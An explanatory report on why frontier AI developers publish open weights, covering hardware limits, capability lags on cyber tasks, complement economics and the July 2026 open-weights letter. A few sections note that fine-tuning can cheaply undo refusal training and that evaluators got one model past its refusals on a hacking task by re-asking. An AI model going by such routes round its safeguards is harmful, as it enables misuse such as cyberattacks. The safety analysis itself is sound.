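# Why frontier AI models are released with open weights, and what this means for safety agreements

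## What is released when model weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Both practices began before the commercial AI boom. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a September 2026 survey by the software analyst firm RedMonk, reports that OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018, held back those of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 over worries about spam and offensive text, and kept GPT-3 closed in 2020.

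As of late 2026, several Chinese companies publish the weights of models not far behind the frontier, the highest level of general capability at a given time, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. This affects safety coordination, which is agreed or tacit restraint among states or developers over dangerous capabilities, such as help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons. A developer that joins a safety agreement can shut down a model it hosts, but it cannot withdraw weights that others have already copied.

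### Weights and their uses

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the function's adjustable numbers, which start out random. In training, computers run the function on text, measure how badly it predicted each token, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If L is the error and w is one weight, each step replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the step size. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, chemistry and programming. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and on tasks whose results a computer can check. This stage, called post-training, turns the text predictor into a usable assistant.

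Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for OpenAI's closed GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Running a finished model (inference) doesn't change its weights, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the arithmetic used in training. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the result of the training run without paying for it.

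They can also fine-tune the model by continuing to train the published weights on a smaller set of new examples. A hospital might do this with its own records, and someone else might do it to stop the model from refusing requests. In distillation, a developer instead trains one model on another model's answers to many questions. This requires only the answers, so it also works on closed models, although their terms of service usually forbid competitors from doing it. Companies also distil their own models. RedMonk points out that Google distilled its small Gemma models from its closed Gemini.

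### From hosted access to full open source

With hosted access, the user sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back. The developer can monitor requests, screen them with a separate program, ban a customer, repair a safeguard when somebody finds a hole in it, or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, raises concerns about the loss of these controls when weights are published. The customer cannot inspect the model and has no say when the developer changes or retires it.

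A developer can instead publish the weights under a restrictive licence. Moonshot, for example, has tightened its terms over time. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the permissive MIT software licence, with one added paragraph requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the licence for Kimi K3, issued a year later, also requires large businesses that sell hosted access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

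Licence terms like these bind companies that have revenue and lawyers, but they are a weak barrier to misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly prohibited it. Most licences also rely on copyright, and it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights.

Under a permissive licence such as Apache, users may run, alter and resell the model largely as they like. The developer still keeps the training data, and often the training code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Fully open-source releases, which would include the data and code as well, are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data asked for by the Open Source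 Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition. A Swiss public consortium is one of the few to have released weights, data and training code together. The missing data matters little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and repurpose a model.

Weights are only part of an AI product. The March 2026 essay *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes current AI systems as a mix of weights, tools (web search, a place to run code) and the software that ties them together. Someone who downloads the weights has to assemble the rest, and may get less out of the model than the developer's customers do.

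### What publication takes out of the developer's hands

A developer cannot recall model weights once people have copied them. If it later discovers that the model has a dangerous ability, it can do little more than delete its own copy, post a warning, and publish a safer successor, which users don't have to adopt.

Users can also remove the safeguards. Monitoring, screening programs and account bans run on the developer's servers, so they aren't released with the weights. Refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, is built into the weights, but fine-tuning can often reverse it cheaply. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken it by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose, and that standard tests can miss the change. Often users can get past refusals without altering the model at all. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight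 model, occasionally refused a hacking task when AISI tested it, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

A developer can act earlier and try to keep the ability out of the model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before publishing it. It is still possible to add the missing skill, but a user has to supply both the examples and the computing power to teach it, so in principle this approach is harder to undo than refusal training.

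The developer cannot see what people do with their copies of the weights. Many users want this privacy. A firm can run the model on confidential documents without sending them to anyone, and it can keep using a version that no supplier will alter or retire. But criminals get the same privacy, and the developer lacks the usage records that companies hosting a model use to detect misuse.

### The hardware limit

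The largest models are too big for ordinary computers. Moonshot AI's technical description of its K3 model, *Kimi K3*, gives the size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a common format, the weights would take up 2.8 trillion × 2 bytes = 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, which take up half a byte each, or 1.4 terabytes in total. The format also stores one 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so a closer estimate is 2.8 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 terabytes. The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. The difference is presumably due to parts of the model that use more bits.

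To run at reasonable speed, the model needs all of that in fast memory. K3 is divided into blocks called experts and activates only 16 of 896 at a time, so it uses 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. This reduces computation but not memory, because the selection changes from token to token. A laptop with 32 gigabytes holds about a fiftieth of the model. An Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip, has a little under 300 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill six of them, and long conversations need more. Moonshot's page names one compatible machine, a Dell server that holds eight B300s. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Fine-tuning all the weights takes several times more memory than running the model, though lighter methods train only a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged.

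Smaller models can run on a good laptop. Google's Gemma 4, for example, has 31 billion parameters and needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight.

Few people can afford the hardware to run K3, but most can still use it, because hosting companies run open models and sell access by the token. This access can be very cheap. AISI calculated that one long simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Because the biggest models are too large for most people to run themselves, hosting companies can provide some oversight by monitoring customers and cutting them off. But a host may choose not to do this, and anyone who runs the model on machines they own or rent avoids that oversight.

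### Who publishes what in late 2026

The companies that publish their best models are mostly Chinese. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they were available by 5 November. By RedMonk's count, Chinese developers typically release weights ten to fourteen days after announcing a model, whereas American developers have often taken a hundred days or more, when they released weights at all. Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM series, most recently GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek published those of V4-Pro in the spring. Alibaba released the full 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8-Max under a licence that restricts commercial use, and only a 27-billion-parameter version under Apache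 terms.

Several American developers publish the weights of smaller models and keep their flagship models closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before the closed GPT-5. The open model scores about nine points lower than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general capability index, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Google likewise publishes Gemma and keeps Gemini closed. Meta, once the best-known open developer, kept Muse Spark closed in 2026 and announced a smaller model distilled from it, Muse Glimmer. RedMonk reported in early September that Muse Glimmer's weights were still "coming soon". In 2025, the French company Mistral published the weights of Magistral Small but not those of Mistral Medium 3, which it offered through an interface. Anthropic publishes no weights for its Claude models and gives the risk of misuse as its main reason.

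RedMonk singles out Nvidia, with its Nemotron models, and the start-up Thinking Machines, with Inkling, as the American exceptions among developers of the strongest open models. Amazon has since joined them with an open-weight model called Ergo. On 1 September 2026, closed models still held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index, a widely used ranking, and open models held the next four, according to Mozilla.

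### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test skills such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption, with five attempts at each. On these tasks GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. The seven-month figure comes from attacks on simulated company networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI has few such networks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence. Its earlier internal tests, on models from January to September 2025, had shown a gap of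 six to ten months.

Epoch AI's often-quoted average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models measures general ability rather than hacking, covers the period from 2023 to about the end of 2025, and sorts models by country. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model on its index, which combines many benchmarks, and counted back to the last day on which the leading American model was no more than one point better. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. It resembles the gap between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier is closed, but the two can differ. An earlier Epoch analysis of open and closed models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of only three months. Meta's Llama probably explains part of the difference, because it was grouped with the closed American models in the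 comparison by country and with the open Chinese models in the other.

The size of the gap also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI estimated that open models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores, which is a generous test. Requiring a strictly higher score makes the gap six months. Epoch thinks its method may understate the true gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed developers do not always release their strongest models. In April 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind across a suite of benchmarks. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the same model was five months behind.

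AISI and CAISI jointly tested a newer model, Kimi K3, just before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a clear ordering of models but no lag in months. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 then became the leading open model on Epoch's separate cyber index, six to seven months behind closed models. That figure and AISI's come from different tests, so they do not show that the cyber gap is widening again.

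The shortest recent estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is for general benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it, and on 3 December placed Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Mozilla measured a lag of 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. In the same data, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5).

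There is disagreement about how these figures will change. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against tracking the gap over the years with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own period. Old tests eventually become easy for all models, which makes the gap seem to close when it has only moved to harder tasks. An Interconnects essay put the historical lag at six to eighteen months and predicted that it would grow, because frontier training increasingly depends on expensive specialised tasks that are easy to keep secret. General benchmarks have not shown the lag growing in the nine months since. But the essay also argued that the most important gains in closed models hardly register on public benchmarks, and counting the days between public scores cannot settle whether that is true.

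## Why would a company give away a model that was expensive to train?

A company that publishes its weights lets competitors sell access to a model they did not pay to train. Publishing the weights can still be profitable if the company makes its money from another product that people buy more of when AI models are cheap. Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol.

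The best-known account of how technology companies exploit this is *Strategy Letter V* (2002), by Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager. Spolsky wanted to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write software that anyone could have for free. The essay *Laws of Tech* suggests that he was influenced by *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

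### Commoditizing a complement

When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and need somewhere to stay, so hotels can charge more. Spolsky concluded that a company should want its complements to be as cheap as possible. A product is cheapest when it is a commodity, meaning that many firms sell versions customers can't tell apart, so a smart company tries to turn its complements into commodities.

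Spolsky's examples come from the computer industry. IBM published the technical details of its personal computer so that other firms could make add-on cards, and cheap cards made the computer more attractive. Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM but refused to make the licence exclusive, so it could sell the same system to every company that copied IBM's machine. Competition then drove down the price of PCs, and Microsoft sold an operating system for each one. Spolsky argued that IBM later spent money on open-source software for a similar reason, because it was becoming a consulting business and clients with free software have more money left for consultants.

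The strategy can backfire. Sun Microsystems sold computers but promoted free software and Java, a programming language whose programs run on any manufacturer's machine. Spolsky thought Sun was turning its own computers into a commodity.

### A worked example

A simple example, which is not Spolsky's, shows when the strategy is profitable. Suppose an AI model is useless without computing power, so customers buy the two together. If the price of the model is m and the price of computing is c, they buy Q = 100 − (m + c) units. Assume that neither costs anything to supply.

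In the first case, two separate companies sell them. The computing company earns c × (100 − m − c), which is highest when c = (100 − m)/2. By the same reasoning, the model company sets m = (100 − c)/2. Both equations hold only when each price is 33.3. Customers then pay 66.7 in total and buy 33.3 units, and each company earns 33.3 × 33.3 = 1,111.

Now the computing company trains an equally good model and publishes it. Nobody will pay for the other company's model any more, so m falls to zero and that company earns nothing. The computing company raises its own price to 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500. Customers benefit too, because they pay 50 instead of 66.7.

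A company that sells both the model and the computing, and has no competitors, gains nothing by giving the model away, because its customers care only about the total price. The most profitable total is 50, which brings in 2,500 however the company divides it between the two.

Publishing the weights also lets other companies host the model. Suppose the price of computing stays at 50, but the company that released the model keeps only a share of the 2,500. A computing company that used to earn 1,111 alongside a separate model seller gains only if it keeps more than 1,111/2,500, or 44%. A company that already earned 2,500 from both products earns less than before at any share below 100%. Training costs reduce the gain further, so a computing company that kept the whole 2,500 would still gain only if training cost it less than 1,389.

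Rival hosts would probably push down the price of computing as well. If there is one equally good rival, and each host chooses how much computing to offer while taking the other's amount as given, the price falls to 33.3 and each host earns 1,111. The company that released the model then makes the same profit it started with, minus the cost of training.

| Arrangement | Total price | Units sold | Model profit | Computing profit |
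|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model and computing sellers | 66.7 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| Free model, one computing seller | 50 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| One company sells both | 50 | 50 | 2,500 combined | (included) |
| Free model, two computing sellers | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 1,111 each |

The computing company could also undercut the model seller while keeping its weights private, by letting customers use the model on its machines at no extra charge. Undercutting alone therefore doesn't explain why it would publish the weights. Publishing might have other advantages, for example reaching customers who insist on running models themselves, or reassuring customers that the model will stay free, since the company can't take the weights back.

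### Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba and the model sellers

Meta gets most of its revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other social products, so it gave up little income by publishing its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, made this argument in 2024, writing that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Fortune (2025) quotes him as adding that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research, whereas a similar release would for closed developers.

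This explains why releasing Llama cost Meta little, but not what Meta gained from it. In 2023 Zuckerberg said that Meta would build generative AI into all its products and that he did not expect much revenue from Llama itself in the near term. But Meta could have used a private model in its products. One possible benefit of publishing is that outside developers improve the model and build tools for it, which Meta can then use. Another is that a free model makes it harder for OpenAI and others to charge for theirs. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, gives this second explanation. It also quotes Zuckerberg's own, different reason, that open source empowers people and prevents power from becoming concentrated.

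Meta's recent behaviour is harder to explain by its business model. It kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, but said in August that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, describes an essay published the same day in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States should help its own open models compete instead of restricting Chinese ones. Nolan also suggests commercial reasons: Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it needed to regain momentum and reassure investors. Meta was an advertising company throughout, so that cannot explain the change. Its position relative to competitors might, because a company gives up less revenue by publishing a model that customers would not have paid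 much for.

Nvidia fits the theory better. It sells chips to companies that train or host models, so it can profit from a popular open model whoever runs it. In the example's terms, it keeps a large share of the extra spending on computing. According to 吕, Nvidia announced in March 2026 that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. The money is also meant for computing infrastructure, research staff and a community of developers who build for Nvidia's hardware. But Nvidia has no reason to want closed developers to fail, since they buy its chips too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the world needs both open and closed frontier models.

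Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its own service, Alibaba Cloud Model Studio. Other cloud companies can host the published models too, so Alibaba has to keep a large enough share of the hosting business. This may explain why the largest Qwen and Kimi models have restrictive licences, which let a developer publish weights and still collect some of the hosting revenue.

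The theory of commoditizing a complement predicts that companies which mainly sell access to models will keep them closed. Anthropic does, and so does OpenAI with its best models. But DeepSeek and Moonshot also sell access to their models, and they publish their best ones even though neither has an advertising business like Meta's or a cloud business like Alibaba's. The theory doesn't explain this, so they must either expect some other benefit, such as wider adoption or help in attracting talent, or lose little by publishing.

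### What economists have found

Some statistical evidence suggests that companies are more likely to publish models when they have less to lose. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models by their scores on a widely used benchmark. A 10-point lead over the best existing open model, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage-point lower chance that the developer would publish the model. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit developers, after allowing for differences such as model quality. These are correlations, and the paper dates from January 2025, before most of the releases that matter now. But they fit the complement theory, because large technology companies have more products that benefit from cheap AI.

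Habibi also built a theoretical model in which a company can either sell access to its language model for a while or publish it immediately and benefit from other people's improvements. A small company has few products in which to use those improvements, so it prefers to sell access. A company that dominates the products in which language models are useful has enough resources of its own that outside help adds little, so companies in between are the most likely to publish. Language models have so many uses that even the largest technology companies may fall into this middle group.

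In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a developer that worries about losing a customer. The developer charges the customer a high or low fee and chooses how open to be, where openness covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. More openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. In a second period, a rival offers its own model at the low fee, and the information the first developer published makes that model cheaper to adapt too.

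Experience with the first model discourages the customer from switching. The more the customer has used that model, the cheaper it becomes to adapt again, and in the basic version of the theory none of this experience carries over to the rival's model. The customer stays if k × Q ≥ η, where Q is how much it used the first model in the first period, k is how much it learns from each unit of use, and η is how open the developer was. Spolsky made a similar point about office software in 2002, arguing that even a free alternative isn't a true substitute until switching costs nothing.

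The developer's best choice depends on k:

- If customers learn little, it can't keep them at an acceptable cost. It publishes everything, charges the high fee and lets the customer leave.
- If they learn more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that switching stays expensive.
- If they learn a great deal, it charges the low fee and publishes more. The low fee encourages use, and the resulting experience keeps the customer loyal.

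So openness can fall and then rise as learning becomes more important. In one of the paper's numerical examples, openness can range from 0 to 1.5. The paper's formulas imply that the developer chooses 1.5 while k is below about 0.19. Openness then drops to 0.32 and climbs to 0.42 as k approaches 0.24. At that point the developer cuts its fee from 2.5 to 0.5, and openness jumps to 1.14.

Xu and colleagues use this to argue that a law requiring full openness could do harm. A developer that expects to lose its customers has no reason to start with a low fee. It charges a high fee instead, so customers may use the model less, and this loss can outweigh the later benefit of easier switching. The problem can disappear if customers' experience carries over to other models.

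The theory assumes that the two models are equally capable and that the developer controls the price of access to its own model, however open it is. The second assumption fits poorly when weights are published under a permissive licence, because any hosting company can undercut the developer's fee. This makes the first strategy, in which the developer publishes everything and still charges a high fee, less plausible for the models that matter most here.

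In *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026), Jamison and Yu of the University of Florida tried to measure what companies gain from openness. They used monthly data from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its licence and the information about its training data, and counted how many developers built on it. They assumed that outside developers choose the most profitable model to build on, that each further increase in openness costs a company more than the last, and that a company learns from outside developers when it makes its next model.

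Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so on this account the companies' choices make sense only if they expect to gain later. A hundred more developers building on a model were associated with a quality score about 0.05 higher for its successor, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the median model scored 0.17. Qwen was the only one of the four main developers with a clear short-run return. That would be expected of a company with a cloud business, although Jamison and Yu attribute it to Qwen's interest in rapid market penetration. The better a model was, the less additional openness helped it attract developers. Their estimates imply that openness stopped helping at a quality score of about 0.43, below the 0.575 scored by the best model in the data.

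These results are weak evidence about why companies publish weights at all. Every model in the data already had public weights, so the study only compares more open releases with less open ones. Jamison and Yu also inferred the costs of openness from the companies' choices, assuming that each company did what was best for it. If a company published for prestige, or because its government encouraged it, the method could count this as expected future profit. They calculated the costs by assuming that each outside developer is worth 2.5 units to the company, but then estimated that value at only 0.03. When they tried repeating the two steps until the numbers agreed, the procedure was unstable. The finding that companies are looking to the future is plausible and matches Zuckerberg's remarks about Llama's revenue, but "less than half" is a rough estimate.

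### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 many of these companies had to take a public position on open weights. Moonshot had just introduced Kimi K3, and American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. If business models determine companies' positions, we would expect the signatories to include companies that sell chips, servers and cloud computing, but not those that sell access to closed models.

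Nvidia's Jensen Huang led a statement in support of open AI, and Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell were among the signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. The following Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which calls for open research and for regulators to support open models. Its founding members include SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and more than 25 other companies. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that the industry was dividing along economic lines, with infrastructure companies favouring open weights and frontier labs more sceptical.

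But Google and OpenAI signed the letter that weekend. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), now lists more than 250 signatories, but Anthropic is still not among them.

Two companies with closed flagship models may have signed for several reasons. A ban on open models could affect the smaller models whose weights they already publish, and Google also sells cloud computing. Signing also required little of them. The signatories ask the government to fund shared training resources, give start-ups access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but none of them promises to publish anything. Although the letter defends distillation as a normal technique, it also makes a concession to closed developers by accepting that they have legitimate concerns about unlawful attempts to extract value from their models.

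Neither reason explains the timing, because OpenAI and Google had the same products on Friday as on Sunday. By Sunday, though, news reports had named them as missing from the letter, and more companies were joining. OpenAI's leaders had also been friendly to the idea from the start. 杨 reports in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* that on the Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed Huang's post about the letter and said he wanted the United States to win in both open and proprietary AI. It seems most likely that the two companies signed because they were concerned about their reputations and signing required little of them. They may instead have needed longer to approve the text.

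Anthropic's absence has two explanations that are hard to separate. It sells access to closed models and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so cheap open competitors threatened its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also long argued that powerful open-weight models are dangerous because developers cannot recall or update them. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) rejected the charge that Anthropic was protecting its business. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

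*一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026) reports that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, responded to the accusation by asking when Nvidia would open CUDA, the software used to program its chips, and whether Microsoft's enthusiasm for openness extended to Windows and Office. Other developers replied with lists of projects that the two companies had already opened. Still, his questions fit Spolsky's theory, which predicts that companies will favour openness in products that are used with their own and be slower to open the products they depend on for income.

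### Inferring motives from business models

Commercial motives are easy to find after the fact for almost any position. They can explain both signing the open letter and not signing it, so they don't tell us much about any one company. The Yicai article of 25 July said OpenAI had refused to sign to defend its commercial position, but by the next day OpenAI had signed. Amazon was also missing at first, and IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) repeated Forbes's explanation that Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor. Amazon later signed too, which could be explained just as easily by its cloud computing business. Microsoft signed on the first day despite its large stake in OpenAI, and 吕 described this as a hedge.

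Spolsky explained Netscape's decision to publish its web browser's code as a way of commoditizing browsers, but he admitted that Netscape's managers probably had no such plan. He thought they had more likely gone along with their programmers, whose choice happened to suit the company's strategy. People at AI companies may likewise favour openness because they believe in it, and a company whose business benefits from openness can more easily let them act on that belief.

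Habibi's correlations are more informative than a plausible story about Meta or Amazon because they draw on evidence from many companies. To predict who would resist a limit on open weights, it also helps more to know what companies would lose than what their executives believe. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion on open models and expects them to help sell its chips, so a strict limit could be costly for it whatever Huang's reasons are. OpenAI signed the same letter, but it earns its money from closed models and would lose much less.

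## What do developers gain from wide adoption of their open models?

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which sells access to its models as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, used to keep its flagship model closed. It opened the model after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and became famous worldwide. Zixuan Li, who directs product strategy at Z.ai, explained the decision on the podcast ChinaTalk in November 2025, saying that a company needs to "expand the cake" before taking a bite of it (transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts*).

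In *Information Rules*, Shapiro and Varian express the same idea as a formula in which a company's reward equals the total value its technology adds to the industry multiplied by the company's share of that value. Openness tends to raise the total value but lower the company's share. For example, a fifth of a $100 million market is worth more to a company than all of a $10 million market.

### Standards and switching costs

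A developer might hope its model becomes a standard that users find hard to leave. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro set out the basic theory in a 1985 paper, *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. In their theory, a customer's benefit from a product is r + v(n) − p, where r is the product's value on its own, p is its price, and v(n) is the extra value of belonging to a network the customer expects to have n users. A telephone has a small r and a large v(n). If two companies make their products compatible, n includes the customers of both. Small or little-known companies therefore tend to favour compatibility, while companies with large networks tend to resist it.

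Language models have little of the telephone's network effect, because someone who asks Kimi K3 to fix a program gains nothing directly from K3's other users. Users do benefit indirectly, because a popular model attracts tools, adapted versions and hosting companies that have tuned their machines to run it. But many of the tools work with other models too. The nearest thing to a common standard for connecting software to language models is the interface of OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed. Moonshot AI's instructions for K3 show how to run it behind a compatible interface, so a customer can often switch models by changing a web address and a model name.

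Switching models is more expensive for a company that has fine-tuned one, because it has to train and test the new model and rewrite instructions that relied on the old model's behavior. But it can reuse its training examples and tests, which may have been the most expensive part. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, when experience carries over to a rival's model in this way, early adoption does little to keep customers loyal.

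The history of Llama also suggests that lock-in is weak. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese developers started by building on Llama. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Shapiro and Varian advised companies in a standards contest to build an early lead and persuade customers that they would win. With open models, an early lead seems to last only until somebody publishes a better model, so a developer has to keep publishing good models to keep its users.

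### How much people use open models

Nobody can count every use of an open model, but downloads are easy to count. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system may download the same files many times, while a hosting company can serve a million customers from one copy. Small models that fit on a laptop probably get more downloads than their commercial importance would suggest.

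Another measure is the number of derivatives, the adapted versions of a model that people upload for others to use. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025 came from Chinese models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. Each derivative shows that someone did at least a little work with the model. But the count weights a student's experiment the same as a product with a million users, and it leaves out the versions that companies keep private.

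Paid use is closer to what a developer wants. The commentator 王智远 writes in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海* (2026) that Chinese models have made up more than 30% of American companies' traffic on OpenRouter every week since February, with a peak of 46%. He gives no source for these figures. OpenRouter passes requests on to many models, so it attracts customers who like to switch between them. Its data exclude businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run the weights themselves.

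Share of traffic also overstates cheap models' share of revenue. If open models processed 40% of tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones, they would account for only about 6% of spending (0.4 × 0.1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1)). The available figures are good evidence that many developers build on Chinese open models, but much weaker evidence of how much the models' creators earn from it.

### Talent and reputation

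In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked why skilled programmers would write software without pay. Part of their answer was that open projects let programmers signal their ability to employers, who can see what each person contributed. Outsiders find this hard to tell in a closed project. The incentive is stronger when more of the people a programmer wants to impress see the work, when effort makes a clear difference to the result, and when the result is good evidence of ability. AI researchers are paid, but they also care about their reputations, and published weights let other researchers check whether a model is as good as its creators say.

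DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a similar explanation in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said that technical people feel a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work, and that openness earns the company respect. He called openness "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He thought secrecy would protect a company only temporarily, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. He even said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing. That was easier to believe at the time, when his hedge fund paid for the company and he said cloud services were not its main goal.

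There is some evidence that the signal matters to employers. Zixuan Li said that Chinese companies look at candidates' papers, public code and competition results when hiring researchers. He also said Z.ai's PhD students can treat work on its GLM models as their main academic achievement. But he said large companies get first choice of candidates because they pay more. A public record that attracts researchers to a company also helps its competitors identify which ones to poach.

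It is less clear whether openness changed who DeepSeek could hire. Liang described the team behind its V2 model as mostly recent graduates and PhD students, none of whom had returned from overseas. DeepSeek had recruited them before R1 made it famous. He also discussed open source and publishing papers as a pair, but a company can publish papers while keeping its weights private.

The evidence on funding is just as hard to interpret. DeepSeek raised its first outside money in 2026, about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that a second round would likely raise at least 80 billion yuan, up from an original target of about 50 billion, because demand rose after DeepSeek introduced its latest model. DeepSeek's open releases made it well known, which presumably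 helped. But investors may have cared mainly about how capable its models were, and about 20 billion yuan of the first round came from Liang himself.

### Trust in foreign markets

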